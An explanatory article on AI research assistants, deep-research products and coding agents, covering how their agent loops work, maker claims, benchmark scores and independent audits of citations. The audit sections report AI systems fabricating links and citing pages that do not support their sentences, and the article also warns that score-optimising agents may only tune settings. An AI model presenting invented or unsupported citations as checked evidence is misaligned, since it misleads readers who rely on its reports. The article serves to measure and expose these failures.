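# AI research assistants and automated scientific discovery: what deep-research products and coding agents are claimed to do, and how they have been assessed

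## What are AI research assistants, and what kinds exist?

AI research assistants are software systems that use a large language model to do parts of research, such as searching the literature, proposing hypotheses, running analysis code and drafting papers. Some return a report with citations a few minutes after a user types a question. Others work for hours on a folder of data, and the most ambitious are meant to take a study from a first idea to a finished manuscript. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell such systems to the general public. Scientists also use tools that were not designed for research. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *ResearchFlow-Eval* that people increasingly run general programming agents directly on research tasks.

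### How an agent works

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, it can only produce text. It cannot open a web page or run a program, and it keeps no memory between uses. An *agent* puts the model in a loop. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as reading the current state, deciding on an action, executing it, observing the result and deciding again. The software that runs the loop is the *harness*, which some authors call a scaffold.

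Suppose the model needs the number of rows in a data file. It writes a *tool call*, a short request in a fixed format that names a tool (here, a terminal) and gives the command to run. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation, so the model can use the row count when it chooses the next step. In the agent that Wiedmann and colleagues built, the loop ends when the model calls a "finish" tool with its answer or when time runs out. The full record of a run, called its *trajectory*, consists of all the actions, tool outputs, code and data, together with the final report. Anyone checking how an agent reached a result, or whether it really ran the experiment it describes, has to read the trajectory.

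A model can read only so much text at once. This limit, the *context window*, serves as the agent's working memory, and engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Citron (2024), in *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, reported a window of one million tokens for Google's first deep-research product. The news digest FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026) lists the same figure for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026. A million tokens would hold several long books, but an agent that runs experiments overnight can fill the space with log files and error messages. The harness then has to summarise or drop older material, and details can be lost, such as why the agent excluded a batch of data on the first evening. Some designers clear the memory on purpose. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe a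 Sakana AI system that can archive and reset its notes at regular intervals, keeping only the best program so far, so that old material does not bias later attempts.

The harness and the instructions can affect results considerably. Wiedmann and colleagues gave an agent four tasks from astronomy and genomics, including estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, and varied the instructions, the time limit and the model. About 54% of the variation in scores was between runs of exactly the same configuration. Telling the agent which specialist program to use, and how, had a larger effect than the size of the model. Asking the agent to verify its answer hardly changed its behaviour, but giving it a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. The study used three sizes of Qwen3.5 and allowed at most 20 minutes per task, so the exact shares may differ for the large commercial systems.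 Still, a score reflects the model, the harness and the instructions together, and a single run is weak evidence about any of them.

### One study in six stages

A hypothetical example shows who does what in a study. An ecologist uses an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, to identify birds at garden feeders, and has noticed that it makes more mistakes at dusk.

In the first stage, coming up with an idea, the ecologist supplies the problem and the agent proposes several remedies, each stated so that an experiment could refute it. One proposal is that adding darkened copies of the training photographs will reduce the mistakes at dusk. The ecologist picks it because it needs no new equipment. For the literature search, the agent queries scholarly databases, opens the papers it finds and writes a summary with citations. It finds earlier work on darkened street scenes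 but nothing on birds. The ecologist provides access to papers behind paywalls and judges whether a result about birds would interest anyone.

For the experiment, the ecologist gives the agent 20,000 labelled photographs, a computer with a graphics processor and a spending limit. The agent writes code that trains the classifier with and without the darkened copies, five times each from different random starting points, so that the comparison does not depend on one lucky run. When a run crashes, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and starts again. The agent works entirely inside a computer, so if the study needed new photographs, a person would have to hang the cameras. Some systems also work in a physical laboratory. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden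 have added language models to the robot scientist Eve, which can now conduct research on brewer's yeast with little human intervention.

In the analysis, the agent finds that correct identifications rise from 71% to 78% at dusk but fall by one point in daylight, and it draws the chart. The ecologist decides whether the gain is worth the loss, and also has to think of problems the agent has missed. For instance, if near-identical shots of the same bird appear in both the training and the test photographs, all the accuracy figures are too high.

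The agent then drafts the paper from its logs, tables and citations. The ecologist chooses the journal, cuts overstated claims and signs the paper. A second agent can review the draft before submission. In Sakana AI's system, an audit agent compares the numbers and conclusions in each draft with the recorded data and sends discrepancies back to the agent that wrote it. Human referees review the paper later, and the ecologist remains responsible for errors. In their survey of the field, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect this arrangement to last, with AI taking over large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to framing problems, judging results and answering for them.

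Authors divide the process in different ways. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) also counts six stages, but gives two to the experiment and two to the manuscript. Jiang and colleagues count seven, four of them before any experiment runs. In practice, the stages don't always run in order, since a failed experiment often sends the work back to the idea. Tie and colleagues examined more than 50 systems, up to October 2025, and found that most did well at two or three stages and were immature in the rest.

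### Three kinds of system

*Deep-research products* cover the literature search and the writing. They search the web or a user's files for minutes to hours and produce a report with citations. OpenAI's lets the user edit the research plan before the search starts and limit the search to chosen websites, according to the company's *Deep research in ChatGPT*. Google offers its product in 150 countries, according to Google's *Deep Research*. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both call theirs "Research". TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) lists Anthropic's as available only on paid plans and Perplexity's as available to some free users once a month.

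*Coding agents* read files, execute commands, and write, run and debug code in a working environment. The best known are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code; Kimi Code comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A researcher can use them to analyze a dataset as easily as a programmer can use them to build a website. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans at $100, $200 and $500 a month, all of which include Codex and deep research. Cheaper plans also include Codex. These tools change very quickly. For one week in November 2026, FORSMILE lists Claude Code versions 2.1.326 through 2.1.330.

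*End-to-end research systems* organise the whole study using their own workflow. Examples include Sakana AI's The AI Scientist and its successor, The Agentic Scientist; DeepScientist, which keeps a growing memory of its findings; and AutoResearchClaw, in which several agents debate. Sakana AI has released The Agentic Scientist as open source, so anyone with computing power and access to a model can run it. The main commercial example is Kosmos, which analyses data that the customer provides. Its maker, Edison Scientific, charged $200 a run at launch and compared it to a deep-research tool in *Announcing Kosmos*. The company later withdrew its founding subscriptions and took applications for a new version, according to *Building AI Native Biopharma*.

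| Kind | The user provides | The system returns | Main examples | Access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-research product | A question, sometimes files or a list of sites | A report with citations | ChatGPT deep research, Gemini Deep Research, Claude Research, Perplexity Research | On general sale, with limits that depend on the plan |
| Coding agent | A task and a folder of files | Code, results and any documents the user asks for | Codex, Claude Code, Kimi Code | Codex comes with paid ChatGPT plans; Claude Code gets frequent new versions |
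| End-to-end research system | A research brief, often with data | A paper or research report, with code | The AI Scientist, The Agentic Scientist, DeepScientist, AutoResearchClaw, Kosmos | The Agentic Scientist is open source; the new Kosmos requires an application |

Several recent products fall between these kinds. Anthropic released Claude Science in beta to its paying users on 30 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for fields such as genomics, and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. Claude Science can handle every stage, but a scientist directs it throughout. Google has split the work into separate experimental tools, and Kohli and Matias's *Gemini for Science* presents one for hypotheses, one for computational experiments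 and one for literature. The hypothesis tool gives individual researchers access to Co-Scientist, a system of agents that propose and debate ideas, which Google DeepMind (2026) described in *Nature* on 19 May.

### A short history

Programs that make discoveries are older than language models. Tie and colleagues trace them back to symbolic AI systems that rediscovered known physical laws, but these worked only in narrow, carefully prepared domains and could not carry out experiments. The current line of work began in 2023 with Coscientist, which connected a language model to robotic liquid handlers and carried out chemical syntheses. The AI Scientist followed in August 2024, and Tie and colleagues consider it the first fully autonomous loop for generating papers. It worked on machine learning, where every experiment is a computer program, and it started from code templates that people had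 written. A second version in 2025 did not use the templates.

Google launched a deep-research product on 11 December 2024, followed by OpenAI on 2 February 2025 and Perplexity on 14 February 2025 (Willison, 2025). Willison thought all three did effectively the same thing. Edison Scientific released Kosmos in November 2025. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, had set up the company because it thought building a product and supporting customers was not the right use of philanthropic money (*Announcing Edison Scientific*).

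In 2026, coding agents became a common base for newer research systems. The first two versions of The AI Scientist used the programming tools Aider and AIDE. The Agentic Scientist, from October 2026, hands each step to a general coding agent of the user's choice. Two other projects, ARIS and Orchestra, add research skills to an existing coding agent without changing its loop. Google's Science Skills, a bundle of more than 30 life-science databases and tools, runs on the company's agent platform, Antigravity. A research system built this way can improve when someone else releases a better model or harness.

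### Checking the results

How well these systems do depends heavily on whether their results can be checked easily. A *verifiable task* has a result that a program can score, such as the share of dusk photographs that the classifier names correctly. An *open-ended task* has no automatic score, so it takes expertise to judge, for example, whether the dusk problem was worth studying or whether the paper explains the improvement properly. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that checking a result in mathematics and program search takes almost no effort, so a system can generate and score very large numbers of candidates. Such methods have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and the answer is often only partly informative. Lange and colleagues also warn that agents which try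 to raise an automatic score step by step may only tune settings, without testing any scientific idea.

Evaluators of open-ended work usually write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and often have a second language model, the *model judge*, score the work. Jiang and colleagues derived 99 rubric items from a published neuroscience paper on decoding movement from brain recordings, and had two models from rival companies score every run. This makes the scores comparable, but it rewards agreement with one paper, so a system that found a different and better method might lose points.

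It also matters who measured a product, because a maker chooses the tasks, the settings and the comparison. In 2024 Google advertised hours of research in minutes. According to Citron's footnote, the claim was based on comparing the time the product takes to write its report with an estimate, rather than a measurement, of how long a person would need to read the pages it browses. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional tasks, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE noted that OpenAI had chosen the conditions, and that the figure for Fable 5.2 left out nine tasks on which a backup model was used. Such figures may be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell how they would change under other conditions.

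Outside evaluations tend to be less favorable, and they quickly become outdated. In *ResearchClawBench* (June 2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory gave seven agents 40 research tasks from 10 fields. Claude Code had the highest average score, 21.5, which the laboratory considered far from reliable rediscovery of the published results. On Jiang and colleagues' task, Codex scored 45.0 out of 100 with GPT-5.5 and 63.4 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

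Makers and outsiders can also reach different conclusions about what produces good results. Sakana AI's own tests suggest that reliable research depends on the layer that coordinates the agents as well as on the model. Jiang and colleagues compared AutoResearchClaw and DeepScientist with plain Codex, all running on GPT-5.5, and neither research system reliably scored higher than Codex. The findings do not strictly conflict, because Jiang and colleagues used a single task and did not test Sakana AI's system. The evidence that the extra layer helps in that system comes from the company's own figures.

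## How does a deep-research product produce a report, and what do its makers claim?

A deep-research product applies the agent loop to reading. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) describes how Google's agent writes queries, reads the results, identifies gaps in its knowledge and searches again, but says little more about its internals. OpenAI is similarly brief about its own product. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), published in September by the LongCat team at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, describes a comparable system much more fully. The commercial products may differ in detail, but they face the same problems.

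### Planning and searching

A request is usually too broad to type into a search engine. In one case, the LongCat team traced a request to review portfolio management with AI, from classical theories to machine learning and rebalancing, using methods published up to April 2024. Several planning agents each searched and read briefly before proposing an outline, so that the plan did not depend only on what the model had learned in training. A judge agent merged the proposals into 19 subsections, each with research questions, names to cover and a few starting sources.

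A critic agent then checked the plan for omissions and found that it covered forecasting but not "Deep Portfolio Theory", an approach that learns from data how much to invest in each asset. A reviser added the topic to an existing subsection before any detailed research began.

To search the web, an agent needs at least two tools. One sends a query to a search engine and returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and the other fetches a page and returns its text. The open research agent described in *DR Tulu* (2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also has a tool that returns paragraphs from scientific papers.

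OpenAI's launch announcement, *Eine Einführung in Deep Research* (2025), includes part of the log of one search. The agent was asked which nano-compound was studied in a 2012 conference article in *Scientific Reports* that did not mention plasmons, which are waves of electrons in a metal. It began with a broad search for nanoparticle papers and got sidetracked by one about carbon particles in caramel. It then found a conference article on plasmonic crystals, which was the wrong one but led it to the journal's category for conference proceedings. When a page seemed to be blocked, the agent looked for a cached copy. It eventually worked out that there were four such articles, connected them with a spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society, and started ruling out the plasmonic ones. OpenAI hid the rest of the log to keep the answer secret. Most of the steps shown depended on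 the results of earlier ones, so the agent could not have planned them at the start.

A search like this could go on indefinitely, so the harness sets a limit. The LongCat team allowed up to 500 searches and 500 page reads per report in one experiment.

### Writing and attaching citations

An agent that has read hundreds of pages can no longer keep them all in its context window. LongCat-DeepResearch therefore gives each subsection to a separate researcher agent, which receives the request, the whole plan and its own assignment. The researchers work in parallel, and each writes up its own findings with citations, so no agent has to summarize the evidence for another agent to write from.

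The harness then joins the sections, and a global editor reads the full draft and decides where repeated material belongs. In the portfolio report, two sections described the same 1992 finding by the economists Fama and French, that a share's sensitivity to market movements did not explain its average return. The global editor assigned the details to one section, and a local editor shortened the other to a brief mention with a cross-reference. The finished report still omitted some required topics, and the cross-reference pointed to "S1.5", an internal label missing from the heading it referred to.

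The plan stays fixed once the researchers start, so a discovery in one section cannot lead to a new section. *CogGen* (2026) presents a more flexible design, in which a reviewer agent reads the draft and can propose changes to the outline. The system accepts a change to the whole report only if the reviewer finds a clear improvement.

Systems also differ in how they attach citations. In LongCat-DeepResearch, the researcher cites its sources as it writes. *SearchArt* (2026) describes a stricter method in which the outline carries tags for pieces of evidence, each chapter's writer receives only the evidence with matching tags, and ordinary code builds the reference list from the stored records. This should prevent invented references, because each citation number corresponds to something the agent retrieved. The code does not check whether a source supports the sentence that cites it.

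The LongCat team also measured how much the workflow contributes. With the same model, replacing a simple search-then-write loop with the full workflow raised the average score on three report benchmarks from 47.0 to 58.1. A newer model added 4.1 points. On smaller sets of questions, simplifying the planning stage lowered the score by 4.4 points, using one researcher for the whole report lowered it by 1.8, and leaving out the editors lowered it by only 0.6.

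More planning did not always help, either. After one round of criticism and revision, the plan fully covered 63.1% of the marking criteria, up from 60.5%, but the finished reports scored slightly lower. All these scores come from automatic judges, and the configurations used different amounts of computation. The large gain from the workflow is fairly convincing, but differences of a point or less could easily be noise.

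### Training an agent to search

A harness can prompt a model to search again, but the model still has to recognise what is missing and write a good query. Developers train this skill with *reinforcement learning*, which doesn't require anyone to write out the correct sequence of searches. The model attempts a question, a program or another model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. OpenAI trained its first deep-research model this way on tasks that required a browser and the programming language Python. The company says the model learned to plan a search over many steps, backtrack and react to what it found.

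The method needs questions, a way to mark the answers and something to search. Marking is easy if each question has one short answer, but *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the conference paper on the first DR Tulu, argues that training on short answers does not extend to realistic long reports. The paper's method updates the marking rubric as the model learns, using new information from the model's searches and differences between its answers, so that the rubric still separates better answers from worse ones.

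Searching is the expensive part of training a deep-research agent. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (Ai2, 1 December 2026) reports that a single attempt often takes more than 100 searches, and that a whole training run can send about 10 million queries. Most developers of open agents buy these searches from commercial services, which limit the number of requests per second. Beyond a certain point, adding processors does not speed up training, because they have to wait for search results.

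Ai2 trained DR Tulu 2 on a simulation of the web instead of the live web. Building the simulation starts with a collection of documents, such as financial filings or scientific papers, and as few as 100 seeds, which can be names or users' queries. A research agent explores the collection from each seed and writes a question and a way to grade the answer. The software then predicts what another agent would search for to answer that question, and downloads the relevant web pages once. The model searches only this local copy during training.

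In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues compared training an agent on live web search with training it in a simulation. Search fees were $4,548 with the live web and $17.52 in simulation, and the average time an attempt spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds to 0.8. When tested on the live web, the model trained in simulation scored 38.2%, compared with 35.4% for the model trained on live search and 27.5% for the untrained model. Earlier researchers had found that an agent can get used to the simulation and do worse on the real web, but that did not happen here. Training with a weaker local search engine produced a better agent than training with a stronger one, and that agent searched more persistently.

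DR Tulu 2 has 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards. It averaged 49.3 on ten benchmarks, while the best earlier open agent averaged 39.6. This is good evidence that small open agents can learn to search without the live web. It is less clear whether the same holds for the much larger commercial models, because they already search far better before any such training.

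### What OpenAI and Google say their products do

In February 2025, OpenAI said that deep research could find, analyse and combine hundreds of online sources into a report at the level of a research analyst. It said the product would do in 5 to 30 minutes what would take a person many hours, and that clear citations and a summary of the reasoning would make each report easy to check.

In a demonstration included in the announcement, a user asks for figures on smartphone use and interest in learning languages in 20 countries, and for advice on where to launch a translation app. The older GPT-4o model lists the countries and makes some general remarks, while deep research fills in a table for all 20. The table is much more useful, but some of its figures cannot be compared with each other. For the developed countries, one column is supposed to show the percentage of the population interested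 in a new language. For Spain it gives the share of people who learned a foreign language at school, for the United States the share who regret losing one, and for Germany a European average for agreement that everyone should speak a foreign language. The advice on which markets to target relies partly on these figures. The agent did label some of its other figures as estimates.

In July 2025, OpenAI added a visual browser to deep research through ChatGPT's agent mode. Since February 2026, users have also been able to connect deep research to other apps and data sources, watch its progress and interrupt it with new instructions.

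Google opened its agent to outside developers in December 2025. Haas and Basu Mallick said that the company had trained it specifically to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, and that financial firms were using it for the early stages of due diligence. In April 2026 Google split the agent into two versions, both running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) recommend the standard version when a user is waiting for the answer and Max, which uses more computation to search and refine, for jobs such as preparing reports overnight. Both versions can search a company's private data, draw charts and let the user revise the plan.

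Haas and Tadepalli promise "rigorous factuality" and "expert-grade analysis" from Max, and say that it consults significantly more sources than the December version and picks up nuances that version often missed. They support these claims with benchmark results and an internal evaluation comparing the new agent with the old one, but a customer can't tell from either how often a report contains a serious mistake.

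The models inside these products change more often than the product names. For its September 2026 report, the LongCat team tested the deep-research modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash selected. Ordinary chat is also becoming more like deep research. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 Pro has been able since October 2026 to run several agents in parallel on parts of a task, and GPT-6 can now start answering before its tools finish running.

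### BrowseComp, DeepSearchQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Makers often support their claims with scores on three tests that have short, checkable answers. The sample questions below are invented to show what each test requires.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that should not be answerable with a single search, according to OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models. A question in this style would be: "Which novel won a regional prize in the 1990s, was written by someone who trained as a pharmacist, and was translated by someone who later became a mayor?" Each clue fits many books, but together they identify one, so the answer is hard to find but easy to check.

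Google released the DeepSearchQA benchmark with its December 2025 agent. It has 900 tasks in 17 fields, and the answer is often a complete list. One example is "Which countries that hosted the Winter Olympics before 1980 used more electricity per person in 2020 than in 2010?" An agent has to identify all the hosts and then look up each one's electricity use per person in both years. It loses credit for missing a country and for including a wrong one.

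Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge and reasoning in more than 100 subjects. OpenAI counted over 3,000 questions in early 2025, while LLM Stats lists 2,500. A much easier question in the style of its chemistry questions would be "How many stereoisomers does the dichlorobis(ethylenediamine)cobalt(III) ion have?" Stereoisomers have the same bonds but different arrangements in space, and this ion has three. A chemist can work this out without a search engine, so a high score on the exam is weaker evidence of search ability than a high score on BrowseComp.

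The September 2026 figures below, including those for Anthropic's models, come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. They are for models with tools rather than the deep-research products. A dash means no figure is given.

| Date | System | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | – | – | 26.6% | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | Gemini Deep Research | 59.2% | 66.1% | 46.4% | Haas and Basu Mallick |
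| April 2026 | Gemini Deep Research Max | – | 93.3% | 54.6% | Google |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – | 57.2% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | – | 63.6% | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 65.0% | OpenAI |
| December 2026 | DR Tulu 2 (4 billion parameters) | 44.6% | – | – | Chen and colleagues |

Progress has been fast. Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard already listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% and GPT-5.5 at 84.4% in June 2026. The best models now get about nine in ten BrowseComp questions right, so it is hard to tell them apart by their scores. Humanity's Last Exam leaves more room for scores to differ. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a related test.

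The scores also depend on the search setup and on how much work the agent is allowed to do. OpenRouter runs BrowseComp on the same model with different search engines and budgets. Its best result as of August 2026 was 89.0%, from Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search engine and up to 25 rounds of search. Haas and Basu Mallick found that Google's agent did significantly better on DeepSearchQA with more searches and reasoning steps. A customer on a cheaper or faster setting may therefore get worse results than the published ones.

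High scores on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA are strong evidence that agents can find obscure facts when they are told exactly what to look for. To write a report, an agent also has to judge which facts matter, which source to believe when two disagree, and sometimes when to leave a table cell empty. A short-answer test would not have caught the percentages in OpenAI's demonstration that weren't comparable, and it gives full marks for a correct answer even if the agent cites a page that does not support it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4% on BrowseComp, but ChatGPT's deep research, running that model, scored 47.2 out of 100 when the LongCat team tested it on tasks whose marking criteria came from expert-written articles.

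## Do the citations exist, and do they support what is said?

Deep-research products promise that readers can check a report through its citations, but a sentence can be wrong even when its link opens on a relevant page. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of failure in investment reports that four products wrote on large American companies.

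### Four tests of a citation

One report correctly valued Synopsys's takeover of Ansys, another software company, at about $35 billion, but it linked to a press release that did not exist. The researchers found no trace of the release in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. Another report correctly said that Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares, but it linked to an analysis of Amazon's earnings that did not give the number.

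A third report said that the UK's competition authority had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace and closed its investigation in February 2024. The report linked to the authority's own page on the case, which is the best source for the closing date, but the timetable on that page gives the date as 3 November. A reader who opened the page without checking the timetable would not have noticed the error.

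A sentence can also repeat its source faithfully when the source itself is false. Each of these cases fails a different combination of tests:

| Case | Does the page exist? | Is it on the topic? | Does it support the sentence? | Is the sentence true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of Ansys | No | – | – | Yes |
| Amazon's shares | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK case against Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
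| Faithful summary of a false page | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most audits check either whether a cited source exists or whether it supports the claim. One study may find that 95% of a report's links work and another that half of its citations lack support, and both can be right. Checking whether the claim is true is harder, because someone has to look beyond the cited page.

### How an audit checks a report

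A long report can contain more than a hundred citations, so auditors leave most of the checking to software. Suppose a report says, "The tram line opened in 2009 and carries 40,000 passengers a day," and links to a page from the transport authority. The software pairs the statement with the link and downloads the page, and a model judges whether the page supports the statement. If the page confirms the year but not the passenger numbers, an audit that splits the sentence into two claims will pass one of them, while an audit that treats it as a single claim will fail the whole sentence.

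The best-known score of this kind is FACT (Factual Abundance and Citation Trustworthiness), which Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *DeepResearch Bench* alongside a separate score for report quality. A model extracts pairs of statements and links from each report, then removes pairs that repeat the same fact from the same page. *Citation accuracy* is the percentage of the remaining pairs in which the page supports the statement, and *effective citations* is the average number of supported pairs per report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) still used both measures in October 2026.

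Citation accuracy ignores sentences that have no citation at all. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, cover these by comparing every statement with every source that the answer lists. Their software fills in two grids with a row for each statement and a column for each source. A cell in the citation grid, C, is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 otherwise. A cell in the support grid, S, is 1 if the source really supports the statement. Multiplying the grids cell by cell and adding up the results gives the number of correct citations, which leads to two measures:

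- citation accuracy = sum of (C × S) ÷ sum of C
- citation thoroughness = sum of (C × S) ÷ sum of S

In the paper's illustration, the same answer gets a different score on each of three measures. Four of its seven citations are correct, so its accuracy is 57%. There are ten possible pairings of a statement with a source that supports it, and the answer cites four of them, so its thoroughness is 40%. Five of its six relevant statements (83%) are supported by at least one listed source, whether or not the answer cites the right one.

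The model judges make mistakes too. When two people checked 100 of DeepTRACE's support decisions, their answers correlated only moderately with the model's (0.62). *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar audit, in which the software chose the same category as the human annotators for 76% of sentences. People also disagree with each other about what counts as support. Random mistakes matter less in an average over thousands of citations, but a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient will shift the average.

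### Do the links exist?

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited pages exist. They took saved answers that ten systems had given to the DeepResearch Bench questions in 2025 and used software to request every link. If a page did not load, the software looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine. If it found one, the link counted as *stale*, meaning the page had once existed. Otherwise, the link counted as fabricated.

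Between 3% and 13% of links were fabricated, depending on the system, and between 5% and 18% were dead, either because they were fabricated or because the page no longer existed. Gemini's deep-research product, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rates of both, with 13.3% fabricated and 18.5% dead. For OpenAI's product, 10.1% of links were dead but only 3.5% were fabricated, so most of its dead links had once worked. Some of those pages may have disappeared after the product cited them.

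Together, the two deep-research products fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with web search. However, Gemini supplied 11,309 of the 15,430 deep-research links, so the 10.7% figure mostly reflects Gemini. OpenAI's deep research fabricated a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary models.

Rao and colleagues also put questions from 32 academic and professional fields to three newer models with web search, and collected 168,021 links. The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share was 4.0% in mathematics and 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

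The authors describe their fabrication rates as lower bounds, but one source of error could inflate them. The Wayback Machine has not saved every page, so a real page that it missed and that later disappeared would count as fabricated. The test also covers only links, so it would miss a reference to an invented article with plausible authors and no web address.

### Do the pages support the sentences?

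Three audits tested some of the same products and came to quite different conclusions. The percentages below are the shares of citations or claims that the cited page supported.

| Product | Du and colleagues, June 2025 | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August 2025 | Haque and colleagues, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 79.1% | 86.0% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 50.3% | 69.6% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 58.0% | 75.6% |
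| Grok | 83.6% | – | 53.2% |

OpenAI's product came last in the first audit and first in the other two. Gemini's accuracy in the first audit was middling, but it averaged 111 effective citations per report, compared with 41 for OpenAI and 31 for Perplexity. A reader who wants many leads might prefer Gemini's report, although it would also contain about 25 citations that fail.

For DeepTRACE, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to the public websites of nine search and research products. In their results, dated 27 August 2025, they put citation accuracy at 40% to 80%. ARI, from the search company You.com, scored lowest among the research agents, at 39%.

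Some of the other DeepTRACE figures are hard to reconcile. DeepTRACE reports that the sources Perplexity listed failed to support 97.5% of its relevant statements, but also that 58% of its citations were accurate. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table and 40.3% in the text. The study is good evidence that support was patchy in 2025, but weaker evidence about which product was best.

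In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether each cited page existed, was relevant and supported the sentence citing it. They gave 14 models the same kind of search agent and 130 research questions, and scored each pairing of a sentence with a cited page. They did not use the commercial products.

Their rates for GPT-5.4 show what can happen to a report with 100 citations, each attached to one sentence. All 100 links open. Six lead to pages about something else, which leaves 94 on the topic. Another 46 lead to relevant pages that do not confirm the sentence, so only 48 sentences have support. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 99 working links, 96 relevant pages and 77 supported sentences. For GPT-5 Mini the numbers were 99, 87 and 39. (Each rate is a share of all the citations, so the rates should not be multiplied together.)

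The other 52 sentences in the GPT-5.4 report are not necessarily false, because the judge also failed a sentence if the cited page did not mention the fact or if the evidence was uncertain. Some features of the method also probably make the scores too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. The software also judges each source separately. If a sentence combines a sales figure from one page with a profit figure from another and cites both, neither page supports the whole sentence, so both citations fail.

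Still, these features alone can't explain such a wide gap between relevance and support. Opening a few links to see whether they look right is therefore a poor way to check a report, because readers have to find the passage that confirms the sentence.

The newest models in these audits are GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three companies have since released better ones. The rates for current products may well be lower or higher, and the ranking of companies may have changed.

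### Does more searching lead to worse citations?

More searching helped Google's agent with short questions, but Onweller and colleagues found the opposite pattern for citations. They limited GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to between 2 and 150 tool calls, and measured how often the cited pages supported the sentences:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
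| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of working links and relevant pages stayed above 92% throughout. The paper summarises the result as a fall of about 42%, the average of falls of 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Onweller and colleagues think the models suffer from information overload, so they keep finding suitable pages but mix up their contents.

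That is plausible, but the scoring method could also explain the result. An agent that has read more pages will probably write more sentences that combine several of them, and the audit penalises such sentences even when they are correct. The study tested only two models, and they behaved quite differently.

The evidence on Gemini's deep research is mixed. In Rao and colleagues' study, it produced the most links and fabricated the largest share. In Du and colleagues' audit, however, it had nearly three times as many effective citations as OpenAI's product and slightly better accuracy.

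Hirsch and colleagues offer better evidence that combining documents causes errors, because they traced mistakes in three open-source research systems to individual agents. In AI-Q, from the chip company Nvidia, only 3.8% of extracts taken from a single page had lost important context. When an agent summarised all the pages found by one search, 62.0% of its sentences had a fault, as did 70.8% of sentences in the research notes written from those summaries. Some of these faults were missing citations, but most of those in the research notes were statements that the agent's own material did not fully support.

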